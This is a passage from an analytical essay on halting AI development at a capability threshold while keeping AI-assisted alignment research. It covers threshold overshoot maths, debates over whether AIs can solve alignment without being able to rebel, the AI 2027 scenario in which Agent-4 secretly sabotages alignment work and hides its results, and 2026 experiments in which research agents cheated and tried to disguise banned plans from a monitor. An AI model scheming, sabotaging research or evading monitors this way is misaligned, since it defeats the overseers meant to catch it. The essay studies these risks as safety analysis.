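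It is just as uncertain when a threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 9 November Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the research threshold. Zinner reports that the next day Anthropic told investors the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

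The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. Basing a halt on a forecast lets the developer stop before the dangerous model exists. But it also gives the developer more discretion, and a company that would lose money by stopping could forecast slower progress to avoid a halt.

Capabilities keep advancing while a company waits for proof that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI lists two signs of Critical self-improvement. The leading indicator is the arrival of a superhuman research agent, and the lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace by the time the lagging indicator was met.

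### How far a model can overshoot

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how quickly these delays add up. Suppose a regulator sets the trigger by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons grow by doubling, so overshoot is easier to express as a multiple of the trigger level than as an added amount.

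Suppose also that time horizons double every 4 months, close to the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate of 4.2 months. Developers test their models every 2 months, and because of under-elicitation, a model's true horizon may be up to 1.5 times its score. The trigger is a score of 8 hours.

1. At one test a model scores just under 8 hours, so training continues. Its true horizon may be almost 8 × 1.5 = 12 hours.
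2. Over the 2 months until the next test, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or about 1.41.
3. At the next test the model scores about 11 hours and sets off the halt. Its true horizon is about 12 × 1.41 = 17 hours.

The overshoot is therefore 2^(2/4) × 1.5 ≈ 2.1, so a trigger set at 8 hours may not detect a model until it reaches 17 hours. If the control limit C is 24 hours, the trigger can be no higher than 24 ÷ 2.1, or about 11 hours, and U must also be at or below about 11 hours.

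Small changes to the assumptions move the highest safe trigger a good deal.

| Assumption changed | Overshoot factor | Highest safe trigger if C is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 11.3 hours |
| Developers test every month | 1.8 | 13.5 hours |
| The halt takes an extra month to start | 2.5 | 9.5 hours |
| True horizons are up to twice the scores | 2.8 | 8.5 hours |
| Horizons double every 2 months | 3.0 | 8 hours |

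The last row matters most for a trigger on AI research, which fires when AI is speeding up AI development. The overshoot therefore grows just as the model reaches the threshold, and a testing schedule that was frequent enough a year earlier may no longer be frequent enough.

The factor of 1.5 for under-elicitation is only a guess, and it would be hard to show that the true figure isn't higher. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all within the current paradigm. If this is right, a regulator can lower T to be more cautious but cannot prove that T + m is below C.

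Testing every two months is an assumption too. OpenAI's framework mainly covers models the company is about to deploy, including some internal agents. It also applies to a model partway through development if forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk before release. A model that improves unexpectedly fast is the most likely to go through training without such a check.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that range. An 11-hour trigger is below 16 hours, but nobody could use these tasks to check reliably whether the frozen model had stayed under a 24-hour control limit. If U turned out to be 20 hours, no trigger measured this way could be both useful and reliable until someone built longer tasks.

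A regulator could avoid some of these problems by measuring something more general, such as perplexity (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen), which OpenAI has proposed limiting. The regulator would then have to work out how dangerous and how useful a model with a given score would be.

### Using the predecessor instead

If researchers work with the predecessor (the last model to test below the trigger), the triggering model only has to be safe in storage. A model that nobody runs can't act, however capable or misaligned it is, so C no longer applies to it.

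In the example, the predecessor scored under 8 hours at the earlier test, and its true horizon was under 12. The only remaining source of overshoot is test error. With C at 24 hours, the trigger could therefore rise from about 11 hours to 16, since 16 × 1.5 = 24.

Using the predecessor allows a higher trigger but doesn't make a narrow window any easier to hit, because the lower end of the range moves too. A predecessor tested 2 months before a trigger at 16 hours might have scored as little as 16 ÷ 1.41, or about 11 hours. Researchers would then be working with a model somewhere between 11 and 24 hours, the same range they would have had by setting the trigger at 11 hours and using the model that set it off. The higher trigger also requires that the previous model had already reached U. If the models are more than two months of progress apart, the predecessor may be weaker still, and the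 window has to be wider than before.

Its real advantage is that developers have had more time to study the predecessor. By the time of the halt, the error of 1.5 may have shrunk, and people have better reason to believe that the safeguards work on this model.

The drawback of the higher trigger is that developers may build a model with a true horizon of about 34 hours, well above C, before they stop. They will already have run that model during training and testing, when it could have tried to escape. OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during an evaluation. The stored model also has to be protected from people. Karnofsky warns that the weights of a model able to automate AI research would be especially attractive to steal, since a state that was far behind could use them to catch up, and he wants security strong enough to resist the best espionage programmes. The developer might also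 be tempted to use the stored model, since it would be a better researcher than any model it is using.

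## The 2025 dispute over AIs able to solve alignment but unable to rebel

Choosing a trigger carefully is worthwhile only if some level of capability is both useful and controllable. In October 2025, in a sequence of short essays called *Against Muddling Through*, Joe Rogero argued that there is probably no such level. He was arguing against plans in which AIs do most of the alignment work. The fourth of his seven arguments is that nobody will get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel.

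He started from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Greenblatt replied in the comments. They agreed on quite a lot, and they still disagreed partly because they were talking about different kinds of AI.

### Rogero's argument

Greenblatt had imagined AIs that outperform the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people do on computers. Rogero accepted that this was a toy example and argued from it roughly as follows.

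1. Solving alignment takes ability of this order. Rogero doubts that much weaker AIs could make meaningful progress.
2. An AI with that ability would notice that its own goals are misaligned. Human instructions are full of conflicts and trade-offs, and an AI that stopped to ask about each one would never finish anything. It therefore has to be good at weighing competing values, and it could probably apply the same skill to its own drives. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs.
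3. It could probably defeat the people overseeing it, given how fast AIs work and how many copies can run at once.
4. There might be a level at which an AI can solve alignment but can neither defeat humanity nor design a successor that could. If so, it is a small target that developers couldn't hit safely with current tools.
5. Companies racing for capability would go straight past it anyway.

Rogero is more than 90% confident that an AI able to solve alignment would be smart enough to wonder why it should. He is only about 60% confident that the abilities in Greenblatt's example would be enough by themselves to take over the world, and says his case doesn't depend on this. The 60% figure still matters for a halt, because it leaves a fair chance that even AIs that are very capable researchers could not take over. The control limit C could be lower than the level needed for takeover, though,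 since an AI might escape its safeguards without being able to take over the world.

The race between companies is a good reason not to trust them to stop voluntarily, but it is a weaker objection to a binding halt, which is meant to stop them. The small target is a bigger problem for a halt, because AI capabilities could overshoot it. In the time-horizon example above, the window had to span a factor of about two, and Rogero doesn't estimate how wide it could be.

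### Solving alignment and speeding it up

Greenblatt concedes that if people handed all safety research to AIs, those AIs would be able to take over, "almost by definition". But he argues that AIs can be useful without doing all of it. Weaker AIs could do a lot of helpful work while people keep them under control, which would let humans apply far more thinking to alignment than they could alone.

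The usefulness level U concerns this kind of help. An AI that can solve alignment by itself could be far above C while one that doubles the speed of human researchers is safely below it. So the window can exist even if Rogero is entirely right about AIs that solve alignment.

He needs the stronger claim that weaker AIs hardly help in order to rule out a window. He told Greenblatt that this was the main point of his essay, saying that AIs can't make meaningful progress on alignment without catastrophically dangerous levels of competence. But he spends much more of the essay on what a very capable AI would do than on why a weaker one would be useless.

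Another reader offered a possible reason, comparing alignment to an excavation. Every extra shovel helps in sand, but bedrock would take breakthroughs of genius, and no amount of human-level AI labour would get through it. The reader guessed that alignment is sand on top of bedrock, with parts of interpretability in the sand and the deeper questions about agency below.

If that is right, research under a halt might go very well for a year and then stop, and nobody would know beforehand how much of the work was easy enough for AIs to do. The 2026 experiments in which AIs ran alignment research largely by themselves can show how fast AIs do the easier work, but they are less informative about the harder problems that would remain.

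### Containing an AI and trusting one

One commenter, when thinking about getting misaligned AIs to help with alignment research, usually imagined that the AIs would know they were misaligned and that people would get useful work out of them anyway. This is the premise of AI control, so even if Rogero is completely right that AIs will notice their own goals, C need not be any lower.

However, it could raise U because such a model has a reason to sabotage alignment research, as Carlsmith fears. Rogero's remark that such an AI would wonder why it should help seems strongest when read this way. He still suspects that any AI able to solve alignment could also escape control, but he wanted to study control further before arguing the point in detail, so it goes mostly unexplored in the thread.

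Greenblatt explained that his thought experiment was instead about AIs aligned enough for people to hand safety research over to them. He hopes that contained AIs would first help humans align these more capable ones. The AIs taking over the research would be only just capable enough to do it, and he thinks aligning them might be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They would need to pursue the intended aims reliably, including on open-ended work that is hard to check, and not scheme against the people in charge, but they would not need to share human values completely. Greenblatt agrees that even this degree of alignment is probably hard to achieve.

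He also asked why Rogero assumed that the AIs would be misaligned. Rogero answered that misalignment was part of the premise, since developers who could already build a powerful AI without misaligned goals wouldn't need that AI to solve alignment. This argument holds only if alignment is a single problem that is either solved or unsolved. Developers might learn to align an AI that is slightly better than the top experts and still need its help to align a superintelligence.

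Rogero doubts the problem divides this way. Nobody knows how to give specific goals to a neural network, weak or strong, and he thinks understanding a weak AI well enough to align it thoroughly would mostly carry over to a superintelligence. But he meant full alignment with human values, and Greenblatt was asking for less.

A research exemption from the halt requires only that the AI be contained. Once the halt ends, developers will presumably build more capable models that eventually exceed C, and people will then have to rely on those models being aligned. Rogero could be wrong about the window and still be right that research inside it won't produce an AI that people can trust with the rest of the work.

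### Whether partial alignment makes a model safer

Rogero thinks that alignment adds "basically zero" safety to a more capable model until people have very nearly solved it. To him, different degrees of misalignment all seem to give a smart AI a reason to usurp humanity. He suspects that people disagree about this even more than about whether a window exists.

Greenblatt thinks AIs are reasonably likely not to scheme against people by default, even once they understand their own motives, and that more effort could substantially improve the odds. He doesn't claim that the default path is safe or that companies should continue on it.

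Some of this disagreement arises because Rogero and Greenblatt are measuring different things. Rogero asks whether making an AI's wrong goals slightly less wrong would help, while Greenblatt asks how likely an AI that hasn't been built yet is to scheme. If a training method halves that likelihood, an AI that schemes anyway is as dangerous as before, but the overall risk falls by about half.

They also disagree about what imperfect goals lead to. A model that exaggerates its results to please its developers is misaligned, but it has no obvious reason to seize power. A much smarter version might infer that controlling its judges would get it better ratings than flattering them. Neither could say at what capability level this would happen, but if it happens only well above the level at which the model becomes useful, partial alignment is very valuable during a halt.

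### The earlier dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had for years argued for something close to Rogero's position. In June 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) answered him in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and a larger number of disagreements, most of them stated without much argument.

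As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky expects AI to start improving itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment, so useful AI would arrive too late to help. Christiano expects a more gradual change, in which AIs start making small contributions by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing fixes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to be able to greatly speed up alignment research too.

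The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is close to the point Christiano described. If the estimate is roughly right, alignment research should also be much faster by now.

Christiano grants that this doesn't make the problem go away, since there is no obvious reason to think AIs will solve alignment if humans can't. But he rejects the argument that self-improvement quickly leads to disaster, because AI speeds up work on alignment as well as on capabilities. A halt with a research exemption is meant to keep the speed-up in alignment while preventing the one in capabilities.

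Yudkowsky also worries about AIs that hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to act. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against AIs that hold back. That seems a good answer for abilities that developers can score, but it is less reassuring for alignment research, where a model could produce work that impresses its judges while leaving out the part that matters.

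Much therefore depends on whether people can check the AI's work. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as saying that humans couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. He calls this probably wrong, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. But he also expects, as Yudkowsky does, that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to notice a failure until it is too late, and people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. This weakens his reply, since solutions in other fields, such as bridge designs, are easy to check partly because bad ones visibly fail.

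Yudkowsky has since given a different reason for pessimism. Even if some AIs are weak enough to experiment on safely, he doesn't think people can solve alignment by studying them and hoping that the results still apply to dangerous ones. He doesn't expect a solution on paper either, and thinks humanity should "back off and augment intelligence", which means making people smarter before going any further with AI. If he is right, a halt could go as planned and still produce methods that stop working on the next generation of models.

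Christiano also answers this in his list, where he says that developers don't have to go directly from using a method on weak AI to using it on very strong AI, because they can keep training and adjusting as capability gradually rises. That favours short halts with small increases in capability between them over one long halt followed by a large increase.

Stopping at the right step may be difficult even if progress is mostly smooth. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought that a way to generate much better training data might disrupt gradual progress. It would then be hard to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than humans.

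### Bowman's plan for early powerful models

Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, based a plan on similar hopes in *The Checklist* (2024). He wrote that it did not commit the company to anything and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He divides the future into three periods.

In the first period, which Bowman thought the company was then in, developers prepare. The second begins when AI can replace people in any job that can be done remotely, including AI research, but is not yet dramatically superhuman. Bowman calls this period "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". AIs would speed up both safety and capabilities research, and people could still follow most of the AIs' work. In the third period, AI is broadly superhuman, and a company that hasn't solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a major error.

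Bowman requires much less of the AIs in the second period than in the third. He would tolerate some marginal risk of misalignment at first, because nobody would trust the AIs with the highest-stakes decisions and people would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. He also wants safeguards that prevent the models from causing serious harm even if they are trying to. But before the third period, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" either alignment or something almost as difficult, such as corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). He expects automated researchers to do much of that work.

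On this plan, Rogero is nearly right about superhuman AI, where partial alignment isn't good enough, but wrong about earlier models. Bowman assumes, though, that risk and capability rise together fairly predictably. He also warns that the second period could end abruptly if advances in AI research start to speed up further advances. Developers could no longer leave a safety buffer and test occasionally, because any significant advance might require new tests. A halt at the start of the second period would give them more time in it.

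A halt might also let developers get by with less alignment than Bowman wanted. He considered a company that aligns its AI only well enough to use it in-house as a research assistant, under heavy monitoring by experts. He thought this would put the company in a "very delicate situation", partly because it needs products it can release widely to stay in business. A halt that also held back its competitors would reduce the pressure to release such products. A research exemption requires only a closely monitored research assistant.

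### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, locks away a suspect model and continues its research with weaker ones. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races ahead and one in which it slows down.

By the spring of 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-3, which is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. It tells people what they want to hear and is honest only about things its training could check. Its successor, Agent-4, arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 understands that its goals differ from OpenBrain's and plans to build the next model to serve its own. It closely matches Rogero's description of an AI that can solve alignment.

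The safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover, but they sometimes give false alarms. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because a Chinese rival is two months behind.

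After someone leaks the team's memo, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

1. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate, but leaves them running.
2. Several dozen outside alignment researchers join. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each about its earlier research. The versions contradict one another, and it emerges that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding its results.
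3. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models, including Agent-3.
4. The researchers build Safer-1, which has to do its reasoning in English. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, against 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any serious plotting.
5. By January 2028, they have used Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is more capable and also aligned.

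Safer-1 is inside the window. It does a great deal of research, and although it would misbehave if it could, its monitorability (how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions) stops it from getting away with it. OpenBrain gives up more than two thirds of Agent-4's speed-up in exchange. Greenblatt's side can take from this that developers may be able to widen the window by building a different kind of model, as well as by stopping at the right capability level.

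Agent-3 is a less encouraging example. One reader asked Rogero whether it was the sweet spot he had ruled out. He guessed that its creators imagined it as too unaware of its own goals, or too incoherent, to see that it had a reason to scheme. That would fit its earlier failure to align Agent-4, when it couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders are also to blame because they were unwilling to give up capability for safety. The older models contribute to a success when there are more human experts and the leaders accept a weaker model. So the same model might be above or below U depending on who works with it and what they are allowed to do.

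The researchers in the story rely on more than the predecessor. They learn a lot by questioning Agent-4 before they shut it down, and a rule against running the triggering model would prevent this. They then train new models, including Safer-1, which a strict ban on frontier training might forbid even though it is less capable than Agent-4. A halt meant to work like this would need to let researchers train safer models up to some limit.

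OpenBrain also loses its lead because of the slowdown. By December the Chinese rival has similarly capable models, and OpenBrain stays competitive only because the US government has forced other American companies to sell it most of their computing power. When OpenBrain builds the superintelligent Safer-4 in April, AIs have written most of the case for its safety, and some of the alignment team beg for more time but don't get it. The model turns out to be aligned, though the people in the story couldn't have been sure that it would be.

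Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions about alignment and that they do not recommend it as a plan. It illustrates what a successful slowdown might involve, but it is not evidence about whether a real Safer-1 would be as easy to contain.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power among more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a verified deal between the US and China and a cautious decade spent solving alignment. In the scenario's slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers produce an aligned Safer-2 about three months after the committee's vote.

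## What automated alignment researchers achieved in 2026

Rogero and Greenblatt disagreed in 2025 about whether an AI too weak to rebel could do much for alignment. By the summer of 2026, researchers could test part of that question. They gave AI agents (models that work on a task by themselves, using software tools) a research problem, let them work on it for days and graded the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did very well in one of these experiments and badly in another. The contrast is some of the best evidence so far on the usefulness level U.

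### Work that an experiment can check

An AI is much easier to use for research if people can tell its good work from its bad work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest tasks to judge are those he calls "number-go-up", where a score measures success. Empirical alignment research is somewhat harder to judge, but he thinks it resembles normal science, where people test ideas by experiment, and that humanity has a good record of evaluating such work.

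Conceptual alignment research is even harder to evaluate. For instance, researchers can't test an argument about how a superintelligence would behave before one exists. They mostly have to think about whether the argument is right, which Carlsmith considers a weak but not useless way to evaluate it. Alignment researchers already disagree about which of their colleagues' work is good.

Developers can train an AI directly on a reliable score, or just use the score to see which changes help. Where evaluation is poor, an AI may learn to get high scores by cheating, or people may not know how to judge its output. Carlsmith hopes to start with the empirical work. A huge amount of it could improve methods for supervising AIs and detecting scheming, which people could then use to automate conceptual research more safely.

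*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI attempts sabotage. Alignment research includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise. AIs could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other AIs notice, and the results would look convincing. Developers would know if the research had simply failed to find a solution, but with undetected errors they would build the next model wrongly confident that it was aligned. A halt could end early for the same reason.

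### Ten alignment failures with a score

The August experiment tested the kind of work that is easiest to judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small, freely available models. The experiment covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure.

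| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's stated belief when the belief is false |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | says things it privately knows are false when under pressure |
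| Hallucination | makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know |

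For each failure, the process went as follows.

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five more agents, the automated researchers, started work in parallel. Each chose a method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or used benchmark data, and a second monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
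4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising.

The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

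If a model goes from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, it has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 43% but a geometric mean of 32%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues excluded any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

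The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they also reduced the bad behaviour under Petri, which audits a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out misconduct.

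Most of the agents' methods were not very original. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. Much of the agents' advantage seems to have come from trying many variations quickly and learning from the scores.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written about one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours, and Chen's team then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

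According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%. The difference is less dramatic than it looks because the agents' figure averages the best results from several runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts, while the human figure averages six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, according to the summary.

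Neither Anthropic nor the paper treats this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. This was a serious handicap because a lack of progress on any one benchmark reduces the total score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capability. The agents could notice such a problem and fix it half an hour later. Picking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores also slightly inflates the agents' result, and Chen and colleagues concede that researchers at leading labs might have done better with more time and resources.

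They conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

A second comparison perhaps tells us more about how much guidance the agents needed. Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea to start from in each of 30 new runs, and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups of runs did about equally well. For problems of this kind, a human starting idea added little, although people had already defined the failures and decided how to measure them.

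### Cheating, and aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to get a banned plan past the monitor by disguising it. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating.

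The agents often wrote down what they were doing, which made them easy to catch. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it found most of the cheating but warns that this might not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The experiment did not test whether safeguards would hold against a model determined to get round them, so it is much better evidence about U than about the control limit C.

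In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It had received some training relevant to alignment but had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment process. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

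This is close to what a predecessor model would need to do in a halt, and it is encouraging that a weaker model could improve a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri audit, whereas in the main experiment Petri was an independent test. Anthropic's full process also has to deal with many problems besides these ten. The paper does not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks, so the result doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace Anthropic's process.

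Some failures are too new or too rare in current models to have a benchmark. Others might appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. The first version of their paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

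Two earlier experiments were similar, and all three gave the AI a numerical score to improve. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak with very little human help. In the other experiment, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and a remote server scored each of their ideas.

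### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without giving it a numeric score to optimize. They gave Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote each paper had spent months on its question, and they graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

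The agents worked on two questions. The first, which is fairly close to alignment research, was about the personas that language models can take on and how well people can control them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already worked on it. The second was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it usually handles. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 to run their underlying model, and further money for computing.

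The automated researchers did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Most of the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck in endless errors.

The original authors still rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas were similar to the authors' own, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the study of personas, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

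The agents could also consult AI reviewers. One reviewer, a separate agent told to act as a strict referee, never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but the papers needed a new approach. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running the model.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative findings instead. They failed mostly by misjudging which ideas deserved a proper test and when a line of work was hopeless.

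Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Better software around the model might also have helped, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and got a similar result. I doubt blind reviewers would have accepted these papers either, since both exceeded the conference's page limit.

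Both of these projects were empirical, like the work by Chen and colleagues, but in these two nobody had told the agents how to measure success. Carlsmith expects empirical research to be harder to automate than number-go-up tasks, and the difference turned out to be large. None of the experiments tested conceptual research.

### What the companies measure

Experiments like these cover a few projects, while OpenAI and Anthropic can observe how AI affects all of their research. However, the companies also choose what to measure and publish.

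On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation.

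The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and calls its measurements preliminary. It also expects progress in AI to rise more slowly than these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

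OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. But it doesn't assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities, and neither does its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

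Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Claude models were therefore rating Claude's own contribution, and a systematic error in the ratings could change the 26% figure substantially.

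Leading a quarter of the tasks also does not imply any particular speedup in research. Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One reason the speedup was not larger is that the slowest remaining step limits the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, earlier in the year, Claude was producing so much code that the people reviewing it had become the bottleneck.

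By November, METR had estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, and it thought that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, but the models' benchmark scores were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. Staff may be overestimating their gains, but bottlenecks could also explain much of the difference.

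Anthropic itself was now less sure that the doubling was some way off. In early November, according to thezvi's *AI #193*, it warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Within days, it told them it had met the threshold.

These figures mostly concern research that makes AI more capable. Raj reports that in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for research done by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power, so these percentages understate the effort. Even so, a halt that moved most of this AI labour to alignment could give alignment research several times as much AI labour without any improvement in the model.

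### Where the results put U

None of the models in the two main experiments had reached a level at which its developer's policy called for a halt. The first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level was GPT-6 Astra, which came after GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic no longer has an unconditional commitment to pause, and Anthropic did not believe that its research had doubled in speed when Chen and colleagues published their results. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but passing that threshold would not have stopped development.

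U is therefore probably at or below Opus 4.8 for fixing failures that already have good benchmarks. A halt at OpenAI's Critical level would leave researchers with models useful for this work. Rogero's stronger claim, that AIs can't make meaningful progress on alignment without being catastrophically dangerous, looks wrong here unless such fixes don't count as progress on the real problem, which he might well argue.

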